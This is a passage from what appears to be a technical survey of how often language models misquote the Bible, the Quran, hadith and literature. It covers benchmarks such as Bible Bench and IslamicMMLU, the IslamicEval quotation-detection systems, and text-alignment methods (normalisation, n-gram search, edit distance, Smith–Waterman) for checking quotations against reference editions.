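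Bobby Gruenewald, the head of the Bible app YouVersion, gives higher error rates in Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*. He says the best model misquotes the most widely indexed translations of scripture "at least 15% of the time", and some models misquote scripture as much as 60% of the time. YouVersion may have good data behind these figures, but the article does not say which models or verses it tested, how many, or when. Gruenewald says some of the errors involve only commas or small changes of wording, and that he regards every punctuation mark as meaningful. His range overlaps with the results from Bible Bench, where the three models got 7%, 32% and 40% of verses wrong. Until someone publishes the method, his figures are better treated as an informed person's claim than as a measurement.

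Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, has had the opposite experience. In *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, he calls the models' quotation of the Bible "stunningly accurate". The worst mistakes he has caught are faulty punctuation at the end of verses and, once, a parenthetical clause missing from the middle of a verse without an ellipsis. He did not count how many quotations he checked, and he may have missed some errors.

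Sanger's setup also differs from Bible Bench's. He subscribes to Claude and Grok, and his published standing instructions tell the model to double-check its quotations and to search the web if it is at all unsure. They also tell it where to download the Hebrew and Greek texts. Some of the quotations he saw may therefore have come from a web page rather than the model's memory. His report is decent evidence that a careful user with a good model and working tools will seldom see a bad misquotation, but it does not contradict a high error rate for a cheap model reciting without help.

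### Recognising a verse and reciting it

Several large tests of scriptural knowledge do not ask for a quotation. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 Arabic multiple-choice questions between December 2025 and March 2026. Of these questions, 1,066 give a surah and verse number and ask which of four options is the verse.

The wrong options are hard to rule out. One is the most similar verse elsewhere in the Quran, another is two places away in the same surah, and the last is a statement that no verse has that number. This last option is correct when the question asks for a verse beyond the end of the surah. Random guessing would score 25%.

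Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.1% on these questions and GPT-5 98.9%, while GPT-4o scored 72.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.6%. The top scores show that leading models of early 2026 could identify very precisely where verses appear, but they do not measure how often those models would have written the verses out correctly. Abdelaal and colleagues say that the format measures recognition, not generation. The answer options are short and have no diacritics, and the model replies with a single letter.

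ALLaM-7B scored only 31.2%, close to guessing, although a preview version quoted 84% of verses correctly in the test by Mubarak and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the model chose its own verses in that earlier test, so it could quote ones it remembered well without knowing their numbers. Such a model may quote an accurate verse when a reader asks what the Quran teaches about patience, but may give a different verse from the one requested when asked for it by number.

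Another set of questions in *IslamicMMLU* comes closer to testing wording. Each question hides one word of a hadith and offers the original word alongside three synonyms written by GPT-4o. A model that picks a synonym misquotes the hadith while preserving its meaning. Gemini 3 Flash chose the original word 95.8% of the time and ALLaM-7B 77.8%. These questions still show the model the correct word, which it would have to produce itself when writing the hadith unaided.

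Small models have more trouble identifying the verse that a question is about. *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* presents 881 questions about 200 verses, graded by difficulty and by how predictable the verse is to a language model. Fanar-1-9B, another model from the Qatari team, answered 41% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its first guess at the relevant verse was correct only 15.6% of the time. Identifying a verse tests knowledge of references, so a model can fail at it and still be able to reproduce the verse word for word.

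*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, October 2026) tested 46 models. They scored very well on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, better than people did. This is encouraging, but a model that correctly answers that Obadiah prophesied against Edom can still misquote his book by writing "drink and swallow".

At least one study has tested consumer chatbots in ordinary use. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) asked participants in Australia and Britain to put questions about Islam to whichever chatbot they liked. The answers came from six systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The team wrote 50 questions but based its conclusions on the 25 with complete responses. Answers often lacked exact hadith numbers and frequently said only that a report was in al-Bukhari's or Muslim's collection. The team did not score the wording,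 but missing numbers make the wording harder to check because each collection contains thousands of reports.

### Novels, plays and poems

Most of the evidence on literature comes from copyright research, which measures how much of a book someone could extract from a model. The extraction tests described earlier found that some models have memorized a few famous novels almost entirely, but very little of most other books. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* reports that, among the models it tested in 2023, the length of text matching the original rose roughly in line with model size.

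Such results depend heavily on how a match is defined, as an example from *The Great Gatsby* shows. Cooper and colleagues print a passage from the scene in which Gatsby says that Daisy's voice is full of money, and the narrator goes on, "That was it. I'd never understood before." The model's most likely version omits the full stop between these two sentences and has a probability of about 78%, while the exact text has no chance of appearing. A scorer that requires an exact match would mark the model wrong every time, even though a listener would not notice the missing full stop if the passage were read aloud.

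Extraction prompts include the text leading up to a passage, so a model can quote more accurately in these tests than in ordinary use. It can also quote less accurately, because the tests sample the whole book, while most users ask for famous lines.

Results for novels do not fully apply to Shakespeare or poetry. If the number of copies in the training data matters for these works as it does for scripture, models should quote the famous speeches very reliably and a minor scene of *Timon of Athens* much less reliably. When a user asks for the opening of the *Iliad* in English without naming one of its dozens of translations, there is no single correct text for the model to reproduce.

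The Arabic results give some reason for caution about quotations from Greek, Latin, Hebrew and Chinese classics in the original languages. Llama 3.1 8B was fluent enough in Arabic to include nearly 800 supposed verses in its answers, but hardly any were right. Whether a model would misquote Virgil as often depends on how often the *Aeneid* appears in its training text, and finding out would require a direct count of the lines it misquotes.

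### Why the figures disagree

Model size explains part of the variation in accuracy. In the December 2024 test, the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights got all six prompts right, the 70-billion model missed only Obadiah, and the 8-billion model got two right. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got all six, while smaller models from the same companies failed on several. Bible Bench tested only cheap models, so its overall figure of 74.6% exact verses probably understates how accurate the same companies' larger models could be.

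In the Arabic results, ALLaM-7B scores 84% on verses and Llama 3.1 8B scores 5%. Size cannot explain this difference because the models are nearly the same size, so their training data is a more likely cause. The same Llama model could recite John 3:16 in English. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced 93% of King James verses exactly in Bible Bench, but in *IslamicMMLU* it picked the right Quran verse by number only 44.6% of the time, even though the correct answer was among the options. The two tasks differ in several ways, and the deliberately confusing options must account for some of the gap, but a good score on one scripture still does not carry over to another.

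How often a model misquotes also depends on how the passage is chosen. Bible Bench tests verses by reference, whether or not people quote them. A chatbot answering a general question selects its own passages and tends to pick famous ones. Akbar and colleagues found that different systems repeatedly cited the same few texts, such as Quran 9:119 and the hadith that actions depend on intentions.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model misquotes 1% of well-known verses and 40% of obscure ones. If nine requests in ten are for well-known verses, users will see an error rate of

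$$0.9\times 1\% + 0.1\times 40\% = 4.9\%$$

If nine in ten verses are obscure and a test samples all verses evenly, the same model has an error rate of 36.1%. Both figures would be accurate. Most people would experience the lower rate, while someone preparing a sermon on an obscure book such as Obadiah would face the higher one.

The same reply can also pass or fail depending on the scorer. *IslamicEval 2025* would mark a quotation with Sanger's missing parenthesis as incorrect, while Bible Bench would record it as an inexact verse with high fidelity. *IslamicEval 2025* would not count a wrong verse number against a model. The difference between scorers is largest for good models, because most of their remaining errors are small.

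Access to tools may affect error rates more than any of the factors above. Bible Bench and the five Arabic results measure only quotation from memory. Users of a chatbot with retrieval cannot always tell whether it looked up a verse or quoted it from memory, and neither can researchers who collect answers from the public, as Akbar and colleagues did.

Almost all of these numbers are for models that have since been replaced. Published data on how often the leading models of late 2026 quote exactly are hard to find, though these models have done well on tests of Bible knowledge. In *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German news report of 17 November, Gruenewald still says that current systems sometimes misquote even well-known passages. The report gives no new percentages, but it says YouVersion is working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for the accuracy of Bible quotations,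 which could supply the method that his earlier figures lack.

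## Finding the passages a model presents as quotations

A program has to find a quotation before it can check it. In the Arabic counts, specialists highlighted every claimed verse and hadith by hand, which nobody could do for a chatbot with millions of users. *Span detection* automates this step by taking a response and returning a list of spans, each with the positions of its first and last characters and a type such as verse or hadith. For the response *The Psalmist writes, "The LORD is my shepherd"*, the correct output is one span, labeled as a Bible verse, from character 22 to character 44, counting from zero and excluding the quotation marks.

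The detector marks quotations without checking their wording, and it has to mark an invented verse as reliably as a real one. Any false quotation it misses goes unchecked. If it marks an ordinary sentence as a verse, the next program will find no such verse and may report a fabrication.

### Signals of a quotation

*TCE at IslamicEval 2025* (ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues, 2025) includes a GPT-4o answer about prayer that contains all the usual signals of a quotation. After the words "He also said", the answer gives a sentence calling prayer the key to Paradise, in the ornate brackets that Arabic writers use for the Quran, followed by a reference to verse 72 of surah al-Nur. No such verse exists, and al-Nur has only 64 verses. The signals make the passage easy to find even though it is invented.

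Each signal is unreliable alone. For example, models also put quotation marks around titles, translated terms and words the user typed. ElKoumy and colleagues relied on introductory phrases. They listed many, such as "God Almighty said", and instructed the model to accept a passage only if it comes directly after one. This rule excludes explanations that only sound scriptural. Taken literally, it also excludes a quotation whose only signal comes afterwards, such as "narrated by al-Bukhari".

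Introductory phrases can also appear with no quotation after them. *Holy Tweets* (2020) used typical phrases to collect 5.8 million tweets, then kept only those with at least three words matching the Quran. All 200 tweets checked by hand contained a verse or part of one. That filter suits a study of how people share the Quran, but in a chatbot's output it would discard the invented verses.

### Unmarked, interrupted and accidental quotations

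Some quotations have no signal. *Shamela* (2016), which describes a large collection of premodern Arabic texts, reports that writers of the period often quoted long passages without setting them off from their own words. A chatbot can do the same when it writes a prayer or a sermon. A verse used this way is not presented as exact, so a checker can reasonably leave it alone. But sometimes there is a signal further from the quotation, as when a chatbot announces a psalm and prints it two paragraphs later without quotation marks.

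Commentary can also split a verse, as in "The LORD is my shepherd," wrote David, who had kept sheep himself, "I shall not want." A single span would include the remark about sheep, which is not in the psalm. Two spans would give the checker two incomplete verses, and *IslamicEval 2025* counts an incomplete verse as an error. The competition's guidelines let a span continue across a verse number but have no rule for commentary. Linking the two spans would solve the problem, but the submission format has no field for this.

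The opposite problem is a phrase that matches scripture but isn't meant as a quotation. An English speaker who complains about "the powers that be" is rarely quoting Romans 13:1, and Arabic speakers often say "praise be to God" without meaning to cite the Quran's opening surah. In *Context-Aware Extraction of Quranic References*, Alireza Sahebi and colleagues treat telling intentional references from accidental overlaps as a central challenge. Their tool combines rules with an Arabic language model. According to Islamic Law Blog's *Data Science Roundup*, the model filters out irrelevant matches by picking out the expressions that the writer probably meant as references.

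Identifying a quotation takes context as well as length, because a genuine quotation can be a single word. *Automatic Detection of Complex Quotation Patterns in Aggadic Literature* (2025) gives the example of rabbis who quote only *bereshit*, "in the beginning". The word occurs several times in the Bible, but a human reader knows from the surrounding discussion that they mean Genesis 1:1. Longer phrases can be ambiguous too. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) found that 1,030 of the Quran's 6,236 verses share their first four words with at least one other verse. "O you who believe" opens 88 of them.

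### Quotation and allusion

An allusion borrows from a text without claiming to repeat it. In *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, Cameron (2026) used language models to look for echoes of the King James Bible in the twelve novels of Cormac McCarthy. He counted 349 allusions and set aside 15 passages that signal their source, such as one in which a character cites "the good book" on living by the sword. A quotation checker would need to check some of those 15 passages and none of the 349 allusions.

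A passage can match a source word for word without being presented as a quotation. In *Blood Meridian*, McCarthy describes a gang riding into a village as "horsemen riding upon horses, all of them desirable young men", which is the exact wording of Ezekiel 23:12, but he does not present it as a quotation. In *Stella Maris*, a character lists language, art and mathematics, and another replies that the greatest of these must be mathematics. A checker that treated this as a quotation of 1 Corinthians 13:13 would wrongly report "mathematics" as a misquotation of "charity".

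The boundaries of a reference are sometimes unclear even to specialists. For *On the Feasibility of Automated Detection of Allusive Text Reuse* (2019), annotators marked the extent of biblical references that editors had already identified in the works of Bernard of Clairvaux, a twelfth-century abbot. The researchers discarded 147 of the 876 references, about one in six, because the annotators doubted that they were references or could not decide where they began and ended.

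Cameron's software found 62 of the 115 allusions that scholars had documented, or 54%. One part of it searched for rare words and phrases shared with the Bible, then gave the matching passages to a language model. In about 94% of the misses, the word search had not retrieved the passage for comparison. "I am the one", an echo of Exodus 3:14 in *The Road*, consists entirely of common words. He found no case in which a model was given the right pair of passages and rejected it. A quotation checker that begins with a word search could likewise lose a badly distorted verse before it reaches a model.

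### Scoring a detector by character

*IslamicEval 2025* assigned every character of a response to one of three classes: verse, hadith or neither. If a class truly has $t$ characters, the program assigns $m$ characters to it, and $c$ of those are correct, the score for the class is

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{m+t}$$

The F1 score falls when the program misses characters or marks too many. The *macro-averaged* F1, or macro-F1, is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

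Suppose a 100-character answer contains a verse and a hadith. The program finds the verse but includes five characters of the introductory phrase, and it misses the hadith completely.

| Class | True characters ($t$) | Assigned ($m$) | Correct ($c$) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0.89 |
| Hadith | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 70 | 75 | 65 | 0.90 |

The program labelled 85% of the characters correctly, but its macro-F1 was only about 0.60. Most of the loss came from the missed hadith, which lowered the score by about a third. The inexact boundary had little effect.

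Quotations in the competition's development data ranged from 6 to 690 characters, so missing one long verse can lower a program's macro-F1 more than missing a dozen short ones. A macro-F1 of 0.90 therefore does not mean that the program found 90% of the quotations.

Mubarak and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 36.17% for a program that marks nothing. Such a program scores zero on two of the three classes, so it could reach at most 33.3% if all the characters were counted together. The organisers may have scored each response separately and given full marks for leaving a response without quotations unmarked, but they do not explain the calculation. The competition's scores can be compared with one another, but not safely with macro-F1 scores from elsewhere.

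### How the competing systems worked

Language models are bad at counting characters, and the teams worked around this in different ways. Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025), in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, let OpenAI's o4-mini write and run Python code. The model picks out a passage, and the code calculates where it starts and ends. Fixed rules then use the 64 characters on either side to help identify the passage's type, trim stray punctuation and resolve nested quotations, such as a verse inside a hadith. The team also *fine-tuned* a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, training it further for this task on 460 examples that mixed competition data and synthetic text.

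*HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to copy out the whole response with brackets and a label around each quotation. The copy may differ from the original in spacing, punctuation or wording, so a second program lines up the two texts and transfers the brackets to the original. This is especially useful for misquotations, because a model could correct a verse while copying it, and the checker needs the uncorrected words.

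ElKoumy and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to extract the text of each quotation from a response. They gave it a few worked examples, told it not to correct or complete anything, and split each response into chunks of up to 800 characters. A program then searched the response for each extracted quotation and discarded those without a match that was at least 90% similar. Without chunking, macro-F1 on the development data fell from 0.765 to 0.719.

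In *Isnad AI at IslamicEval 2025*, Emad Eldin (2025) used AraBERT, a much smaller Arabic model that labels each token instead of writing text. Hardly any annotated examples were available, so Emad Eldin used rules to generate 93,099 of them by placing genuine verses and hadiths between stock phrases such as "God Almighty said" and "narrated by al-Bukhari".

| System | Macro-F1 | F1, verses | F1, hadiths |
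|---|---|---|---|
| BurhanAI: o4-mini with code | 90.06% | 89.47% | 86.99% |
| HUMAIN: GPT-4o copying with brackets | 87.20% | 86.61% | 85.11% |
| BurhanAI: fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini | 87.10% | not given | not given |
| TCE: Qwen3-235B with worked examples | 86.11% | 86.60% | 80.51% |
| Isnad AI: AraBERT with generated examples | 66.97% | 72.39% | 48.94% |
| Marking nothing | 36.17% | not given | not given |

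The test data contained only 104 responses, so the one-point spread between HUMAIN, the fine-tuned model and TCE means little. Al Adel and colleagues conclude that small models can beat large ones at this task, because none of their three best results came from GPT-5 or the full-size o3. Their detailed comparison only weakly supports this, since o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.81, the same as the best full-size GPT-5 run and slightly below o3.

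### Why fixed patterns fail on distorted text

Isnad AI used rules only to produce its training data, and a trained model did the detecting. Mubarak and colleagues call the system rule-based and conclude from its low score that lists of rules and patterns cannot cover the many ways in which models distort quotations. Their conclusion is probably still right, because the generated examples contained only authentic wording, so the model was not trained on garbled verses. On the development data, Isnad AI found 78 quotations and missed 101, and it tended to miss them entirely. Emad Eldin suggests adding artificially altered texts to the training examples.

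For comparison, Emad Eldin built a simpler program that stored every verse and hadith, with and without diacritics, along with overlapping segments of 5 to 15 words, and searched each response for exact matches. On the development data, it found only 30% of the characters that belonged to verses. Its macro-F1 on the test data was 34.80%, slightly below the organisers' score for marking nothing.

In a nine-word verse, changing the middle word breaks every five-word segment. An invented verse has no segments in the database, so an exact search can find this most serious kind of error only by accident. Exact searches can also miss genuine quotations. *The Prophet said so!* (2024) tried to find hadiths in tweets by checking whether the tweet contained a complete hadith, which failed when people quoted only part of one. Checking whether a hadith contained the whole tweet failed when people added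 a comment. Neither method could handle spelling mistakes.

The exact search also marked 467 passages that were not quotations, averaging only 12 characters. Some were probably matches to the Quran's very short verses. Verse 20:1 consists of two Arabic letters, *ta* and *ha*, which also appear next to each other inside ordinary words such as *shurutuhu*, "its conditions".

Approximate matching can find a verse with a few changed words but not an invented one, which has no source text to match. A language model can find an invented verse from how the response presents it, which is probably much of why the systems built on large language models did so much better.

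### The 2026 competition

*When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* describes the second edition of IslamicEval, which divides each citation into four kinds of fragment: ayah (Quranic verse), matn (the text of a hadith), isnad (its chain of narrators) and claimed source. The 2025 edition ignored verse numbers and narrators when scoring detection, so a detector did not have to pass them on to the next step. The new labels let a later program check whether a correctly worded hadith is in the collection the chatbot named. Scoring still uses character-level macro-F1, now over five classes including "neither".

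The finer division creates new boundary problems. A chatbot might write: Umar reported that the Prophet said, "Actions depend on intentions" (al-Bukhari 1). The quoted words and the claimed source are clear, but "the Prophet said" could be the end of the isnad or the beginning of the matn. The review *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (2026) reports that programs can already separate isnad from matn well on stable collections, but that exact boundaries are not always clear in longer classical texts. A program can therefore find the right region and still lose points over a boundary that people also disagree about.

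Entrants may use only models with at most 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), which excludes Qwen3-235B. This limit may reduce accuracy only slightly. On the 2025 development data, ElKoumy and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.751 from Qwen3-8B and 0.765 from Qwen3-235B, which is almost thirty times larger. But Jais-13B scored only about 0.13 in tests by Omayrah and colleagues, who used a different method, so the choice of small model and method matters a great deal. A good small detector would need little enough computation to run on every reply.

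*Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) set 1 August 2026 as the deadline for entries. The results were due at ArabicNLP, a conference held alongside EMNLP in Budapest, which Birzeit University (2026) lists for 24 to 29 October. The organisers do not appear to have published any scores by early December, so the available figures date from 2025 and cover only Arabic answers about Islam.

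## Matching a quotation against an authoritative edition

Once a detector has marked a claimed quotation, a program can compare it with the reference edition in five steps:

1. Normalise both texts, removing differences that should not count.
2. Look for the quotation as an unbroken string in the edition.
3. If it is not there, search for passages that resemble it.
4. Align the quotation with each of these candidates.
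5. Score the differences.

People still have to choose the edition and decide how close a match must be.

### Normalising both texts

Two texts that look identical on a screen can be stored differently. The letter é, for example, can be one character or a plain e followed by a separate accent. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines *normal forms* that remove such differences. NFC joins the letter and its accent, and NFD separates them. NFKC does the same as NFC but also replaces characters such as the long s (ſ) of early printed books with ordinary ones. These conversions rarely hide anything that matters in a quotation, but other kinds of normalisation can hide real errors.

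| What the program removes | Why | What this can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Editions and writers differ | In Psalm 110:1, "The LORD said unto my Lord", swapping the two titles makes no difference |
| Punctuation | Editions differ | In Luke 23:43, "I say unto thee, To day shalt thou be with me in paradise", moving the comma to after "To day" changes the promise |
| Arabic vowel marks | Most modern texts omit them | In Quran 9:3, other vowels in one word turn "God is free of the idolaters, and so is His Messenger" into "God is free of the idolaters and of His Messenger" |
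| The small sign (hamza) on the Arabic letter alef | Writers often leave it off | *an* ("that") and *in* ("if") become the same word |
| The small raised alef in the Quran's traditional spelling | Ordinary Arabic spelling rarely uses it | In Quran 1:4, *mālik* ("owner") and *malik* ("king"), both recognised readings, become the same word |
| Hebrew vowel points and cantillation marks | Many texts omit them | In Exodus 23:19, the consonants of "milk" also spell "fat" |
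| Hebrew vowel letters | Spelling varies between manuscripts | *shor* ("ox") and *sar* ("prince") become the same word |
| Greek accents | Many digital texts omit them | *tís* ("who?") and *tis* ("someone") become the same word |
| Early modern English spelling | Printers had no fixed spelling | In *Richard III*, "sonne of Yorke" is a pun on "son" and "sun", and a modern spelling has to choose one |

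ElKoumy and colleagues measured the effect of removing Arabic diacritics. Their system retrieves passages and has a language model judge whether the quotation matches any of them. With GPT-4o as the judge, removing diacritics raised the number of false Quran quotations the system accepted from 19 to 28 out of 70. It accepted three of 30 false hadiths either way. It is unclear why keeping the diacritics helped, because the published prompt includes an instruction to ignore them. The model may have used them anyway, and the competition counts a wrong diacritic as an error.

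Some spellings differ even after diacritics are removed. For example, the Quran's traditional Uthmani spelling writes *salah*, "prayer", with the letter waw where modern Arabic has alef. Omayrah and colleagues therefore allow small differences when they check verses. They measure similarity by the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order. On their development data, a strict search accepted 85% of the correct verses, while one that required 90% similarity accepted 93%. The share of accepted verses that were correct fell only from 95% to 93%.

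A program can avoid most of the losses in the table by using heavily normalised text only to find the passage, then comparing the quotation with the passage in its original spelling. Al Adel and colleagues index every verse and hadith in both raw and normalised form, which makes this possible.

### Looking for the exact words

The program next looks for the normalised quotation as a *substring* of the edition, an unbroken run of characters. It should search the running text rather than each verse separately, because quotations often span more than one verse. Omayrah and colleagues instead split a quotation at each asterisk, bracketed verse number or run of three or more non-Arabic characters, and check the parts separately.

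An exact match shows that the edition has these words in this order, but not that the excerpt represents the passage fairly. "There is no God" is an exact substring of Psalm 14:1 in the King James Version, which reads "The fool hath said in his heart, There is no God."

For hadiths, Omayrah and colleagues got their best results from strict substring matching. About 97% of the hadiths that passed were ones the annotators had labelled correct, but the test also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. The 97% is a little surprising, because the competition's guidelines count an incomplete hadith as an error, while a substring search accepts any verbatim excerpt. Such excerpts must have been rare in that small set, or the annotators labelled them correct.

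### Searching for similar passages

If the edition does not contain the exact words, the program has to find the passage that the quotation most resembles. With one quotation and one Bible, it could compare the quotation with every verse. The 31,102 verses of the King James Bible average about 25 words, so a 25-word quotation needs about 20 million word comparisons, which take a modern computer less than a second.

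Larger searches need a faster method. *MiqraBERT* (Smiley, 2026) describes a project to find parallel passages in the Babylonian Talmud, which has about 1.8 million words. Comparing every 20-word passage with every other would have taken one machine roughly 20 years. The researchers instead reduced each word to its two rarest letters and looked for groups of four matching words within five-word stretches. This search took 11 seconds. In English, the method would reduce both "believeth" and "believes" to "bv", so the search would ignore the old ending. "Beloved" would also become "bv", which is why the method requires several matching words close together. *Shamela* used a similar method on Arabic texts and traced one sheikh's biography from a work of 1359 through two later works to a modern one.

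ElKoumy and colleagues search the Quran by voting. Each word of the quotation adds to the score of every verse that contains it. Verses score higher if the matching words are close together, are in the right order and make up a large share of the verse. If the same method searched the King James Bible for "pride goes before a fall", Proverbs 16:18 would get votes for "pride", "before", "a" and "fall", but not for "goes", because the verse has "goeth". The system then merges neighbouring verses from the same surah, in case the quotation covers more than one.

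For hadiths, the same team uses character *n-grams*, overlapping strings of up to seven characters. A vote by words treats "believeth" and "believes" as unrelated, but they share five three-character strings, from "bel" to "eve". A weighting called TF-IDF makes rare strings count for more. The simplest form of TF-IDF gives a string the weight $f\log(N/d)$ if it occurs $f$ times in a passage and appears in $d$ of the collection's $N$ passages.

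With GPT-4o as the judge, the whole system accepted 145 of the 147 correct quotations in the development data, so the search must nearly always find the right passage when a quotation is accurate. This is weak evidence about how well the search handles altered quotations, because the system labels a quotation incorrect whether the judge rejects the true source or the search never finds it.

N-grams can also consist of words. If $Q$ is the set of n-grams in the quotation and $R$ the set in the reference passage, two common measures of overlap are

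$$\text{containment}=\frac{|Q\cap R|}{|Q|}\qquad\text{Jaccard similarity}=\frac{|Q\cap R|}{|Q\cup R|}$$

Containment suits partial quotations because it ignores the parts of the passage that the quotation leaves out. Jaccard similarity falls when either text has material that the other lacks.

Overlap in word sequences can disappear when the changes are evenly spread. Liebl and Burghardt (2020), in *Shakespeare in the Vectorian Age*, quote a line from a Terry Pratchett novel: "By the stinking of my nose, something evil this way goes". Many readers will recognise the witch's couplet from *Macbeth*, "By the pricking of my thumbs, Something wicked this way comes". Only four of the 11 words differ, but the two versions have no three-word sequence in common, so a search based on such sequences would miss the match.

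Al Adel and colleagues deal with this variety by trying a series of methods and stopping at the first confident match:

1. Look up the exact text, then the normalised text.
2. Compare three-character strings.
3. Search by meaning, and have a second model re-rank the results.
4. Compare character by character, allowing for partial matches.
5. Count shared words.
6. Compute the Jaccard similarity of three-character strings.

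This design matches accurate quotations almost instantly. But because the program searches by meaning before it compares characters, a passage on the same subject could end the search before the program reaches the verse that the quotation distorts. Al Adel and colleagues do not report how often each step supplied the match. Their system's final verdicts on the test data were 88.6% accurate, compared with 89.8% for ElKoumy and colleagues and 86.1% for Omayrah and colleagues. Three quite different searches therefore gave similar results.

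Whatever the method, searching only the cited verse can make a misplaced quotation look invented. In the December 2024 test, Llama 3.3 70B answered a request for Obadiah 1:16 with the New International Version's 28-word text of verse 15, adding only the word "For" at the start. The reply has little in common with verse 16.

### Counting the differences

The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program computes it by starting with short pieces of the two texts and extending them one word at a time. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the reference and the first $j$ words of the quotation. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and

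$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(the quotation lacks a word)}\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(the quotation adds a word)}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c & \text{(the words match or differ)}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. Here is the full grid for a reference that reads "one and only Son" and a quotation that reads "one and only begotten Son":

| | (start) | one | and | only | begotten | Son |
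|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| and | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Son | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives the answer, which is one edit. Tracing back the choices that led to that cell produces the *alignment*, which pairs the matching words and leaves "begotten" unpaired.

*Word error rate* divides the number of edits by the length of the reference:

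$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. It can exceed 100% if the quotation is much longer than the passage.

A program can count character edits in the same way, and the two counts sometimes differ sharply. Chiariglione (2020), in *Shakespeare in the Eighteenth Century*, a master's thesis on finding Shakespeare quotations in novels, gives an example in each direction. A scanned text that splits "merely players" into "me rely players" contains one character edit, an added space, but two word edits. Replacing "grace" with "dignity" in Hamlet's "Angels and ministers of grace defend us" is one word edit but six character edits. Chiariglione searched for twenty quotations and scored how well each method ranked true matches above false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Counting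 characters scored 0.638, counting words 0.609, and combining the two 0.737.

Neither count reflects how much an error changes the meaning. If a model leaves "not" out of a 25-word verse, the word error rate is 4%, the same as if it had left out "the".

### John 3:16 from two translations

An error by Llama 3.3 70B in the same December 2024 test shows how these measures work. When asked for the New International Version (NIV), the model wrote "one and only begotten Son". Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024), a summary of the test, gives the temperature as 0. That setting turns off random sampling, so random sampling probably didn't cause the model to add "begotten".

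The table aligns the reply with the NIV and the King James Version (KJV) at every point where the three differ.

| Reply | NIV | KJV |
|---|---|---|
| one and | one and | (nothing) |
| begotten | (nothing) | begotten |
| whoever | whoever | whosoever |
| believes | believes | believeth |
| shall | shall | should |
| eternal | eternal | everlasting |

Compared with the 26-word NIV verse, the reply inserts one word. Compared with the 25-word KJV verse, it inserts two words and substitutes four. The scores below disregard capitals and punctuation.

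| Measure | Against the NIV | Against the KJV |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 1 | 6 |
| Word error rate | 3.8% | 24% |
| Character edits | 9 in 128 (7%) | 22 in 137 (16%) |
| Three-word sequences of the reply found in the verse | 22 of 25 (88%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

The reply is closer by every measure to the NIV, the translation the user asked for. A checker that tolerated a 5% word error rate would accept the reply, although the sentence appears in neither translation.

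Of the 25 three-word sequences in the reply, 24 occur in the NIV or the KJV. The exception is "and only begotten", where the wording switches from the NIV to the KJV. A checker that compares a quotation with several translations can therefore detect this kind of conflation when a second translation contains the words missing from the closest one.

Even this evidence needs care. The Amplified Bible translation adds explanatory words in brackets, as in "His [One and] only begotten Son". If normalisation removes the brackets, the odd phrase becomes an exact match, though the rest of that verse differs a good deal from the reply.

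### Partial and interrupted quotations

Edit distance as defined above compares two whole texts, so it penalises accurate excerpts. "An haughty spirit before a fall" accurately reproduces the last six of the 11 words of Proverbs 16:18, but the five missing words give it a word error rate of 45%.

*Local alignment* looks for the best-matching stretch within two texts. The standard method, the Smith–Waterman algorithm, fills a similar grid with scores instead of costs:

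$$H(i,j)=\max\{0,\;H(i-1,j-1)+s,\;H(i-1,j)-g,\;H(i,j-1)-g\}$$

Here $s$ is positive if the two words match and negative if they differ, and $g$ is the penalty for skipping a word. The zero lets a new alignment begin anywhere, so a poor start doesn't lower the score of a good match later. The best matching stretch ends at the highest score in the grid. Smiley reports that one system for Hebrew and Aramaic improved its detection of partial reuse from 73% to 93%, mainly by switching from whole-text to local alignment.

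Local alignment can also discard the errors a checker needs to find. Given "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want for anything", it matches the first nine words and leaves out "for anything". A better rule for quotations lets the alignment skip words at either end of the reference passage without penalty but requires it to account for every word of the quotation. To apply this rule in the edit-distance grid, set the first column to zero and take the lowest number in the last column.

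An interruption in the middle of a verse needs different treatment. Liebl and Burghardt's search tool sets the penalty for a gap of $n$ words at $1-2^{-n/m}$, and $m=1$ worked best in their tests. The penalty is then 0.5 for a one-word gap and 0.875 for a three-word gap, so a long aside is penalized little more than a short one. *Automatic Detection of Complex Quotation Patterns in Aggadic Literature* describes ACT, a tool that finds biblical quotations in rabbinic texts. ACT matches the fragments of an interrupted quotation separately, then raises their scores if they come from the same verse.

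### Rewordings and embeddings

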